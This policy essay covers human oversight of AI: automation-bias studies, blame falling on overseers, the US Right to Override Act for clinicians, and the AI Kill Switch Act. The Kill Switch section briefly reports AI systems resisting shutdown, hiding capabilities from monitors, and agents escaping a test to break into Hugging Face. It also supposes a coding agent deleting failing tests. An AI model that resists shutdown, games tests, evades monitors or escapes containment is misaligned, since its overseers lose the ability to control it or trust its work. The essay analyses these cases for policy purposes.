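*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which overseers did far worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3%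 to 45.5% (the match with the knee study's figure is a coincidence). The AI was simulated and its error rate was high, so these results can't be used to predict error rates in a clinic. They do suggest that a run of good advice can make even experts less likely to catch bad advice.

Article 14 relies partly on tools that help overseers interpret an AI's output, and these may not help much. In a trial published in December 2023 by a team led by Sarah Jabbour, advice from a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by over 11 percentage points. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy still fell by about nine points when the advice came with the AI's explanations.

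### Recruiters, lenders and judges

Oversight can also fail because people ignore good advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025).

The team first had 528 members of the public add up numbers within a time limit and decide how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. It then trained AI systems to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used applicants' gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version left both out. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with help from the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well. The team told those with an AI which version they had.

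The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Without an AI, they somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI led them to discriminate against women. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports that most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Yet participants chose the applicant the AI rated higher only about 55% of the time, even when the gap between the ratings was large. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

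Adding up numbers is a poor stand-in for a job, and participants complained about the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the advice. They might trust a familiar system more. Interviews with 13 of them may be better evidence about real workplaces. They saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. If a bank's own practices are discriminatory, an overseer who thinks this way will not correct an AI that has learned them.

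Better AI can also make overseers less attentive. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters at the job site Jobindex, cites an earlier experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but, when given a higher-quality one, did worse than inexperienced recruiters. The experimenters called this "falling asleep at the wheel". *Check the box!*, another hiring experiment, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they verified the AI's advice.

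The evidence from courts is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI advice, reports that judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. In sentencing, a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges departed from the advice, so some overrides may reflect prejudice. But another study found a subset of judges who outperformed the algorithm. A statistical model given more information about the cases predicted these judges' decisions better and the weaker judges' decisions worse. This suggests that the better judges used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked.

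These results support Green's doubt about oversight as a general safeguard, but not the stronger view that people can't oversee AI. The clinicians were trained to read scans and could check the AI's output against them, whereas a loan officer who sees only a score has nothing to check it against. Oversight seems to work when the overseer has independent evidence and enough time to look at it.

Some defenders of oversight also value it for reasons besides accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, counts accountability and empathy among the kinds of fairness that oversight can serve. The Berlin research institute HIIG regards human judgement as indispensable in ambiguous credit cases, where there may be no settled right answer. Counting errors can't refute either claim. But neither claim justifies letting bank officers worsen decisions in clear-cut cases, and a bank could reserve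 human judgement for the ambiguous ones.

Better design can improve the ratio of good reversals to bad ones. Wang and colleagues proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis whenever it is more likely to mislead than to help. Using a simulation based on existing readings, they estimated that this would cut automation bias by 41.7%. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, explore a similar approach for health care predictions that are less accurate for some groups of patients. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases that the trainer knows to be wrong. Gaudeul and colleagues want companies to monitor the combined decisions for bias and let overseers record why they overrode the AI. This comes close to Green's institutional oversight, because the company has to prove that the arrangement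 works, not just that it has an overseer.

### How the overseer gets the blame

Suppose the loan officer has 200 files to check in an eight-hour day, or 2.4 minutes for each. The system refuses one applicant over unpaid bills that belong to someone with the same name, and the officer confirms the refusal. Months later an investigator spends an hour on that file and finds the mix-up. The log shows that the officer had the file on her screen, could have reversed the decision with a button and had completed a course on automation bias. The error looks obvious in hindsight to the investigator, who doesn't see the other 199 files or the manager who set the quota.

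The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the company that designed the system, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, but such lapses are predictable when a company has someone monitor a machine that almost never needs intervention.

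The AI Act doesn't fine individual overseers, but their employers can discipline them, and criminal or professional law may apply in serious cases. An overseer would also struggle to show that the AI had misled her. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that it is hard to tell whether an AI unduly influenced a decision without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, people disagree about what an unbiased decision is, because a developer's statistical measure of fairness may differ from what EU discrimination law requires. An overseer who follows the developer's measure could therefore approve an unlawful result.

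The threat of blame also distorts her decisions. If managers question only the officers who depart from the AI, officers will stop departing from it. If managers punish every missed error, officers will reverse any decision they doubt, including more of the correct ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that overriding the AI should not harm the careers of staff who are judged by how many cases they process.

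A fairer test is whether a competent person could have caught the error under the same conditions. The bank could mix files with known errors into the normal workload and count how many its officers find. If they find 40 of 100 at the normal pace, an officer will probably miss any given error, and whoever set the pace is responsible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) discusses software that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. An overseer can't spot an unfair score without watching the video, so an employer that leaves her no time to watch causes her to miss most of them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist with a question about who is responsible for oversight. An employer should also record how much time that person gets.

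### Can higher penalties keep oversight real?

A client can't tell whether the human behind an AI-assisted audit or medical report was able to overrule the AI. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, considers whether a contract can solve this problem. A provider with capable overseers could promise to pay a large sum if its work fails, which would be too expensive for a provider without them. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, models how large a sum the courts would enforce. The model covers penalties in contracts, not regulators' fines.

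Suppose a failed audit costs the client €100,000 and the client can prove a failure 80% of the time. A promise to pay €100,000 is then worth only €80,000 per failure on average. Proof gets harder if the software that checks the work makes the same mistakes as the software that produced it. If they share 40% of their errors, the chance of proof falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. To compensate the client fully on average, the provider must then promise 1/0.48, or about 2.1, times the loss.

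Courts may refuse to enforce such a sum. Since a 2015 judgment of the UK Supreme Court, English judges strike down an agreed penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer supposes that judges could accept maintaining human oversight as such an interest, but only in markets where these promises distinguish good providers from bad ones. Whether the promises do so depends on how much people expect courts to enforce, so the legal limit depends on what people expect it to be.

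In the model, the next expected limit for England is 1 + 3 × *F*(*m*), where *m* is the multiple of the loss that people now expect courts to enforce and *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which that multiple is enough. If people expect 2, it is enough in 46% of cases, so the next values are 2.4 and then 3.1, and the series settles at 4. If people expect 1.5, it is enough in only 1% of cases, and the series falls to 1, which is plain compensation. The tipping point between these outcomes is 1.77. In the United States and Austria, by Bauer's reading of their law, the limit always ends at 1.

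A provider also can't credibly promise more than it can pay. In January 2026, insurers began excluding generative AI from some policies. In the model, if providers can cover only 1.5 times the loss for long enough, expectations fall below the tipping point and stay there even after insurance returns.

The calculations are sound, and a proof checker has verified the logic of this last step, but the inputs are much weaker. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised oversight as a legitimate interest, and the values are calibrated assumptions rather than estimates from data. The English limit of 4 comes from a case about default interest on a loan. Lowering the limit to 3 raises the tipping point to 2.2 and reduces the upper outcome to 2.8. If the limit is slightly below 3, the upper outcome disappears.

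A larger promise is also unlikely to preserve oversight. The provider pays whenever the work fails, whatever the reason, so an overseer is worth keeping only if she prevents enough failures to cover her cost. Suppose the AI fails in one audit out of a hundred and she would prevent 40% of those failures. If the promise compensates the client in full for a loss of €100,000, she saves the provider 0.01 × 0.4 × €100,000, or €400 per audit. Raising the promise to four times the loss increases this to about €770. If a careful review costs €1,000, the provider will drop it in either case. If the AI failed in one audit out of ten, the same overseer would save €4,000 per audit even with the lower promise. Penalties therefore encourage oversight most when the AI is unreliable, and least when it is so reliable that overseers become inattentive.

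Companies can also avoid the legal limit by writing the promise as a price reduction, which the English rule on penalties doesn't cover. Bauer accepts this and shows that a low limit can never cost the parties more than redrafting the promise would. The refused loan applicant gains little from any of these clauses, because she isn't a party to the contract between the bank and its supplier.

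## A clinician's right to disagree with an AI: the US Right to Override Act

Article 14 gives an overseer the means to disregard an AI, but it doesn't stop her employer from punishing her for doing so. The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill in the US Senate, would require health care employers to let doctors, nurses and other professionals depart from an AI system's advice, and would forbid retaliation against those who do.

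Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced the bill, S. 2997, on 9 October 2025. At a committee hearing that day, MeriTalk reported, he described nurses who cannot override software without permission from a supervisor "three floors away", and workers whose employers had sanctioned them for disagreeing with an algorithm. LegiScan's tracking page, *Right to Override Act* (2025), lists no action since the Senate sent the bill to the health committee on 9 October. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its current term ends in early January 2027.

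### Two nurses and a sepsis alert

A few years ago, an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure arrived at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. The computer system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the charge nurse told Adam Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter, according to Scientific American. A large dose of fluid can be dangerous for people with kidney failure. IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that the supervising nurse told him to follow the standard protocol anyway, and that the patient got different treatment only after a nearby physician intervened.

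Without that physician, Hart would have had to give fluids he thought harmful or disobey his supervisor. Most US employers can dismiss a worker without giving a reason, although union contracts and some state whistleblower laws protect many nurses.

Ms. Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis in California, doubted a software alert for sepsis but followed its prompt to draw the patient's blood. The draw exposed him to a risk of infection, and the test was negative. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports that she believed she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. The hospital replied that the blood test was recommended but not required, and that it disciplines nurses only for overrides "blatantly against standards of care". If the hospital is right, she had more freedom than she thought, and a clear written policy might have been enough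 to change her decision.

### What the bill would require

The bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" an AI system's output. Withholding the fluids would count, even if the clinician didn't press a button or file a form. The bill's definition of an AI system covers both software that learned from data and software that only applies clinical guidelines, as many older hospital alerts do.

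The Act may not protect a clinician who refuses a treatment required by the hospital's protocol rather than recommended by the AI. In Henderson, the software predicted sepsis, and the hospital's protocol linked that prediction to a dose of fluid. A nurse could agree that the patient has sepsis and still refuse to give the fluid. Her employer might then argue that she had broken a hospital rule without overriding any AI output. That argument would be weaker if the software itself had recommended the fluid.

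An employer that uses such a system would need a written policy under which the software's output does not replace professional judgment. The policy would have to let clinicians override the output promptly when they judge it appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. The employer would have to tell staff about the policy and train them in how and when to override, how the developer built the system and where it may be biased. A committee that includes any union representing the clinicians, and at least as many non-managers as managers, would meet at least quarterly and recommend changes. The employer would have to review the recommendations but could decline to adopt them.

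The policy must also prohibit sharing "override data" (records of who followed or departed from the AI) that identifies an individual or a small group. A hospital could still report that its nurses reject most sepsis alerts for dialysis patients, which would help it fix the software. The bill doesn't restrict collecting override data, and it doesn't specify whether a department that passes a nurse's record to her manager has "shared" it.

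Different bodies enforce different parts of the bill. The large penalties in its text apply only to retaliation.

| Breach | Who can act | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No proper policy, training or committee | Department of Health and Human Services | Civil penalties, under the procedure for breaches of health privacy law |
| Retaliation for an override or a complaint | Department of Labor | Up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 per repeat violation |
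| Retaliation for an override | The worker, in federal court | Back pay and other losses, or up to triple damages; also $5,000 to $20,000 per violation |
| Retaliation for a complaint | The worker, in federal court | The same, but with $10,000 to $100,000 per violation |

State attorneys general could sue over any breach.

Under these rules, Hart could have refused to give the fluids as soon as he judged them wrong for the patient. He would still have needed a physician to prescribe a different treatment, since nurses usually can't. If the hospital had then moved him to a worse schedule, he could have complained to the Department of Labor. The bill's burden of proof comes from a law that protects airline whistleblowers. Hart would have had to show that the override contributed to the move, and the hospital would then have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have moved him anyway.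 If the hospital had dismissed him and he had sued, the court could have temporarily reinstated him. The hospital could not have used an arbitration clause in his contract to keep him out of court.

### When the clinician is wrong

The bill protects an override if the clinician judged it appropriate "at the time", even if the patient later dies. It also defines retaliation broadly enough to include a poor performance review. A hospital might therefore find it hard to correct a nurse who keeps rejecting alerts that turn out to be right.

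The California Hospital Association and its allies made this objection to AB 2575, a similar California bill. Their letter, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), says that clinicians could override the software without review, and that a hospital could become liable for responding to their mistakes through peer review or discipline. It also says that clinicians already "retain full oversight and responsibility". If they do, a right to override takes little from hospitals, and the dispute is about what a hospital may do after an override.

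Patients can die when a clinician wrongly overrides an AI. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises research by Nahass and colleagues on a system that automatically called a hospital's emergency team when software detected that a patient was deteriorating. Fewer inpatients died with the system in use, although this association doesn't prove that the alerts saved them. The AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* describes another system, TREWS. When clinicians confirmed its alert within three hours, patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner. But one of the researchers said that most earlier systems of this type had been wrong much more often than right.

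Suppose 20 of 100 sepsis alerts are correct. A nurse rejects 30 of the 80 false alarms and 2 of the 20 real ones, so about 94% of her overrides are right. She spares 15 patients an unnecessary test or treatment for each septic patient whose care she delays. As with the loan officer's reversals, counting the correct overrides isn't enough to judge them. If the alert calls for a blood test, the trade is probably a bad one, but it may be a good one if the alert calls for a large dose of fluid for patients with kidney failure.

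The best argument for protecting overrides that turn out to be wrong is that a nurse can't know in advance which ones those will be. Without that protection, she would tend to follow the software, like the loan officer who fears blame. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote AB 2575, also told Capitol Weekly, for its article *AB 2575*, that nurses would still have to meet the standard of care. The federal bill leaves malpractice claims intact and doesn't prevent a licensing board from acting against a dangerous nurse.

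That leaves the nurse who is often wrong but has not yet harmed anyone badly enough to face a lawsuit. Congress could protect only overrides that a competent professional might reasonably have made, but the Department of Labor would then have to judge clinical questions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026 because, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that such questions were beyond the expertise of the state's Labor Commissioner. The federal bill largely avoids this problem by relying on the clinician's own judgment, but it also protects some careless overrides. Expressly allowing confidential peer review that leads to coaching would reduce this drawback.

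### Override logs in court

The ban on sharing override data has an exception for civil, criminal and administrative cases about malpractice, negligence or any breach of law. If Hart's patient had died of sepsis, her family's lawyers could have obtained a log showing the alert and his refusal to act on it. The bill would protect his job but would not prevent the family's claim against him.

Fear of such a claim could lead clinicians to follow the software's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to act as jurors in cases where a doctor's treatment had harmed a patient. The participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting an AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Hart rejected advice of this kind, since large doses of fluid are standard for sepsis and his reason for refusing was specific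 to one patient.

Hiding the logs from courts would protect clinicians but harm injured patients, who may have no other evidence of what happened. A log can also help a careful nurse if it contains her reasons. The bill doesn't require a place to record them, but a hospital could add one. A note such as "dialysis patient, physician called" would take seconds to write.

The federal bill protects only those who override an AI, so it does less for a nurse who follows a wrong alert. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) reports that employers often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool errs. Ortega described a "double bind" in which workers take the blame if they follow the machine and risk retaliation if they don't. The April 2026 version of California's AB 2575 also protected workers who relied on the software (California Assembly,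 2026). It would have prevented developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a worker's failure to override was the real cause of the harm. The federal bill has no equivalent, so a hospital could still try to shift the blame for a bad alert to the nurse who followed it.

### Would hospitals give up the tools?

The California coalition warned that the liability provisions would force hospitals to reconsider using these systems. It also argued that compliance costs fall hardest on hospitals that serve poor patients. Patients would be worse off if a hospital dropped a useful alert for that reason. The University of California estimated that the April version of AB 2575 would cost it about $30 million a year, mainly to audit systems and extract proprietary data from vendors.

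The federal bill doesn't contain the same disclosure rules, so that estimate doesn't apply to it. But staff training would have to cover how each system was developed and what data went into it, and a small clinic may struggle to get that information from a vendor. Because the bill's definition includes simple guideline software, the clinic might have to provide this training for low-risk tools too. In 2023, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, according to survey data in the Assembly's analysis. Many would probably accept more training rather than give up those models, though nobody has tested this.

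Unions have their own stake in the outcome. Mary Turner, president of National Nurses United, endorsed the federal bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases, and accused health care companies of using AI to cut nursing staff. A committee that includes the union may argue about jobs as well as safety, though the union's interest in jobs doesn't make its safety argument wrong.

California now has a partial version of the federal scheme. Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment, but vetoed the protection against retaliation the same day. California nurses have stronger legal backing for their judgment but no new remedy if their employer punishes them for using it. If they rarely override alerts they believe are wrong, that would support Markey's view that a formal power to override is worth little without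 job protection.

### When an insurer's AI says no

The Right to Override Act also covers professionals who decide for health insurers whether to pay for treatment. An insurer's doctor who approved a hospital stay that the software had marked for refusal would have the same protection as Hart. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary told its staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth says the algorithm is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. A class action over its denials is pending.

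Several laws instead regulate the denial itself. Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part, though they may use one for administrative support and to detect fraud. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets AI assist but requires a physician or another qualified professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The two states generally cannot impose these rules on health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work.

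The California approach depends on how carefully the physician reviews each request. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software flagged them. Cigna said the software was a simple sorting tool and involved no AI. With or without AI, a doctor who signs after 1.2 seconds adds no medical judgment. The Texas rule is stricter, but it is unclear whether software has "partly" made a decision if it flags a request and a doctor refuses it after studying the file.

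H.R. 10210, a bill in the US House, is meant to prevent professionals from approving AI decisions without checking them. According to Skeete (2026) in *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*, a licensed professional would have to evaluate the patient independently and could not presume that the AI was right. Insurers would also have to disclose their use of AI and the reviewer's credentials when they deny a claim.

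Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, is running an experiment called WISeR that uses AI in six states to help decide whether to approve selected services in advance. Medicare says that licensed clinicians make the final decision to refuse. But it pays the companies that run the reviews a share of the savings, which gives them a reason to refuse care even when a clinician makes the final decision. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Senate Democrats Take Action to Roll Back Trump AI Care Denial* announced a resolution to end the experiment.

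Patients who appeal against insurers' refusals often win. The health research organisation KFF found that private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals of advance approval that patients or their doctors appealed in 2023. This figure includes decisions made without AI, and insurers don't publish a separate rate for decisions involving AI. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges a reversal rate above 90% for refusals linked to the company's algorithm.

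Such rates don't show that most refusals are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and some win by supplying a missing document. But only 11.7% of the refusals in KFF's data led to an appeal. Out of every 1,000 refusals, insurers reversed about 96 on appeal, while 883 went unchallenged. If a quarter of those 883 were mistaken, about 220 patients were wrongly refused care, more than twice as many as won an appeal.

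## A government's power to shut a model down: the US AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models. It would also authorise the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a shutdown after a serious incident. Such an order would halt the software itself, whereas a clinician who overrides an alert changes one patient's care and leaves the software running for everyone else.

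Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. In September, Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported that the Senate had no timetable for voting on Senator Kennedy's bill or two other AI bills.

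The sponsors argue that no US law requires a developer to be able to switch off a powerful model. They complain that the government "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June 2026 to shut down two Anthropic models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Perez also finds that no US law written for AI lets a public authority halt a running system.

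### Who would need a switch

The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others, for example as a hosted service, if the system meets two financial thresholds. Training it must have taken computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide the system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

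The bill doesn't cover a bank that uses such a model only to score its own applicants, because the bank doesn't offer the model to anyone. It could cover a software company that builds someone else's model into a product for its customers. It doesn't require a developer to have a shutdown switch for its strongest model if only the developer's own staff use it.

The revenue test may leave a larger gap. The bill counts revenue from "such technology", which could mean covered AI systems in general or one particular model. If it means one model, even the largest developer's newest model would not be covered until the year after its release, by which time a successor may have replaced it. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could close this gap when updating the definitions, which the bill calls for within 90 days of enactment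 and every year after that.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary must also consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. These steps would disrupt innocent users the least, but the Secretary does not have to require them. The binding rules are due within 90 days, while the government's voluntary standards for shutting a model down are due within 180. Companies might therefore have to build the switch before those standards are published.

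### What counts as an incident

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four types:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
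- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The thresholds are uneven. An accident that kills nine people may not count, but the loss-of-control category requires no harm. Suppose a customer asks a coding agent to repair a program, and the agent deletes the tests that the program keeps failing. The agent has arguably pursued passing test results instead of a working program. On a literal reading, the developer would have to report this within 15 days, and the Secretary could issue an order. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

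Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill answers the first question and most of the second, but the objection is fair on the third.

The bill also makes the Secretary wait to act on a known danger. If a developer's engineers found that a released model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the Secretary could not order a stop, because nobody would have died and the model would not have pursued a goal of its own. The bill might not cover the government's June order either, though its sponsors cite that order as an example. The government issued it after learning of a way around a model's safeguards, and a bypass that researchers demonstrate doesn't clearly fit any of the four categories.

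Fifteen days is also a long time to wait for a report in an emergency. Perez notes that California and New York require disclosure within 24 hours if an incident at an AI developer poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Secretary could investigate without waiting for a report and could subpoena documents, but would first need to know that something had happened.

### Would the Hugging Face break-in count?

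Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the incident. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI described the break-in as part of an evaluation of its models' hacking abilities, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported.

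The department could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and another company's servers are not a controlled environment. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, so OpenAI could reply that agents still working on their exercise were still being tested. The harder obstacle is that the agents ran partly on a model OpenAI had not released, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out both obstacles.

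The break-in probably would not have counted, at least for the unreleased model. This may be because the text on Lieu's website, dated 13 July, predates OpenAI's disclosure by eight days.

Some exclusion for tests makes sense, because developers provoke bad behaviour in order to find it and would test less if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on reporting AI incidents, has a narrower exclusion. Its rule on models that deceive their developers exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". An exercise that measures hacking skills is not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. With similar wording, Lieu's bill would cover a break-out during such an exercise and still exempt ordinary tests, although Congress would also have to extend the bill to unreleased models.

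### The order and the appeal

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order can range from suspending one account to a complete shutdown. The company must then preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic review, and report the incident to Congress.

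Because the company keeps the weights, it can restart the model if the order turns out to be a mistake, and investigators keep their best evidence. But a model the government considers dangerous still exists, and someone could steal it.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so the process can take up to a week. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

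Users have neither option. A credit union that scores loan applications with the model, for example, may learn of the order only after the model stops responding, since the bill requires no advance warning. If the developer doesn't challenge the order, the credit union can't petition in its place. It could try to sue under the general law on federal agencies, but a court might hold that the bill's own procedure rules out such a lawsuit. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the problem of business continuity within days of the bill's introduction. One remedy would be to let hospitals, lenders and other dependent users apply for temporary access while the model stays off for everyone else.

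A company that disobeys an emergency order risks a fine of up to $20 million a day. Other violations, such as failing to build the switch, carry fines of up to $2 million a day. Before imposing a fine, the Secretary must hold a hearing if the company wants one, and must consider the company's culpability and good faith.

The higher fine would ruin a company that only just meets the revenue test, since $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day. A company that earned $50 billion a year from its model would take in $137 million a day and could cover the fine with three and a half hours' revenue. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) observes that the scheme would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. But even a rich company couldn't keep its model running just by paying the fine, because the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce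 the order, and a company that defied the court would be in contempt.

### More than one switch

A company that obeys a shutdown order can stop only the copies of the model it controls. The order goes to the company that operates the model and doesn't bind a business that has downloaded published weights or a thief who has stolen them. If another large company offers the same model through its own cloud service, the Secretary may need to send it a separate order. The four shutdown capabilities work best for models that never leave their developer's servers.

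AI agents further complicate a shutdown. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the connections between the agent's program and its tools and services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, their processors and the power supply. If a developer stops the model after an agent has sent payment instructions to a bank, the bank may still carry them out, and the agent's program may switch to another company's model and continue. The bill doesn't specify the order in which to apply its measures, none of which reach the servers, processors or power supply.

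In experiments, some AI systems have also tried to prevent their own shutdown, so a reliable stop needs controls that the system can't alter.

Perez compares stopping powers by asking what can physically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies the stop and whose knowledge counts. All four answers are easy for an escalator, because anyone who sees a trapped rider may press the button. A chemical plant needs trained operators, because a sudden halt can cause the explosion it was meant to prevent. A railway controller must consider the trains behind the one that stops. Stopping an AI agent can involve all these difficulties at once.

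The bill's greatest weakness is that it gives deployers, such as banks and hospitals, no formal way to report an incident or request an order, even though they may notice a model's misbehaviour before the developer does. Under Perez's proposals for the EU, the authority would have to investigate credible evidence from a deployer and give a reasoned decision within a set time.

### What other governments can stop

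California nearly required a kill switch two years earlier. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model, its training and every derivative under their control. Operators of large computing clusters would have had a similar duty in some circumstances. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would use the switch, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

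SB 1047 covered training as well as use, so it would have reached unreleased models that Lieu's bill leaves out. But it gave the power to shut a model down to the developer. Perez describes Lieu's bill as the first US proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. The same objection applies to the $100 million test in Lieu's bill.

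| Law or bill | Who can order a stop | Trigger | What it acts on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident that has occurred | The company's model and access to it | Before a House committee |
| SB 1047, California | The developer | Conditions the developer sets in advance | Training, the model and derivatives the developer controls | Vetoed in 2024 |
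| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | The model's availability on the EU market | Law |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The running system | Law |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | The competent state agency | A serious incident | The running system and its market availability | Law |

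The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The article uses the word "request", but ignoring one carries the same maximum fine as breaking Article 14. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is 3%, or $1.5 billion, which equals 75 days of the highest US fine. The Commission can act before a disaster happens. However, its power is over the model's availability on the market, and no public authority may press the "stop" button that Article 14 requires in high-risk systems.

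South Korea's law has the most useful trigger for an emergency, because it lets an agency act before anyone is hurt. Whoever receives the agency's request must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown, so an agency could order a company to use a switch that the company doesn't have. Any central agency may make the request, and Perez doubts that a power spread across agencies would work in a real emergency.

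Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension or recall. For systems already running when the law took effect, the state may act on a risk of serious harm, even if no serious incident has occurred. This wider power lasts for a transition period of 12 months, or 18 months in health care, education and finance.

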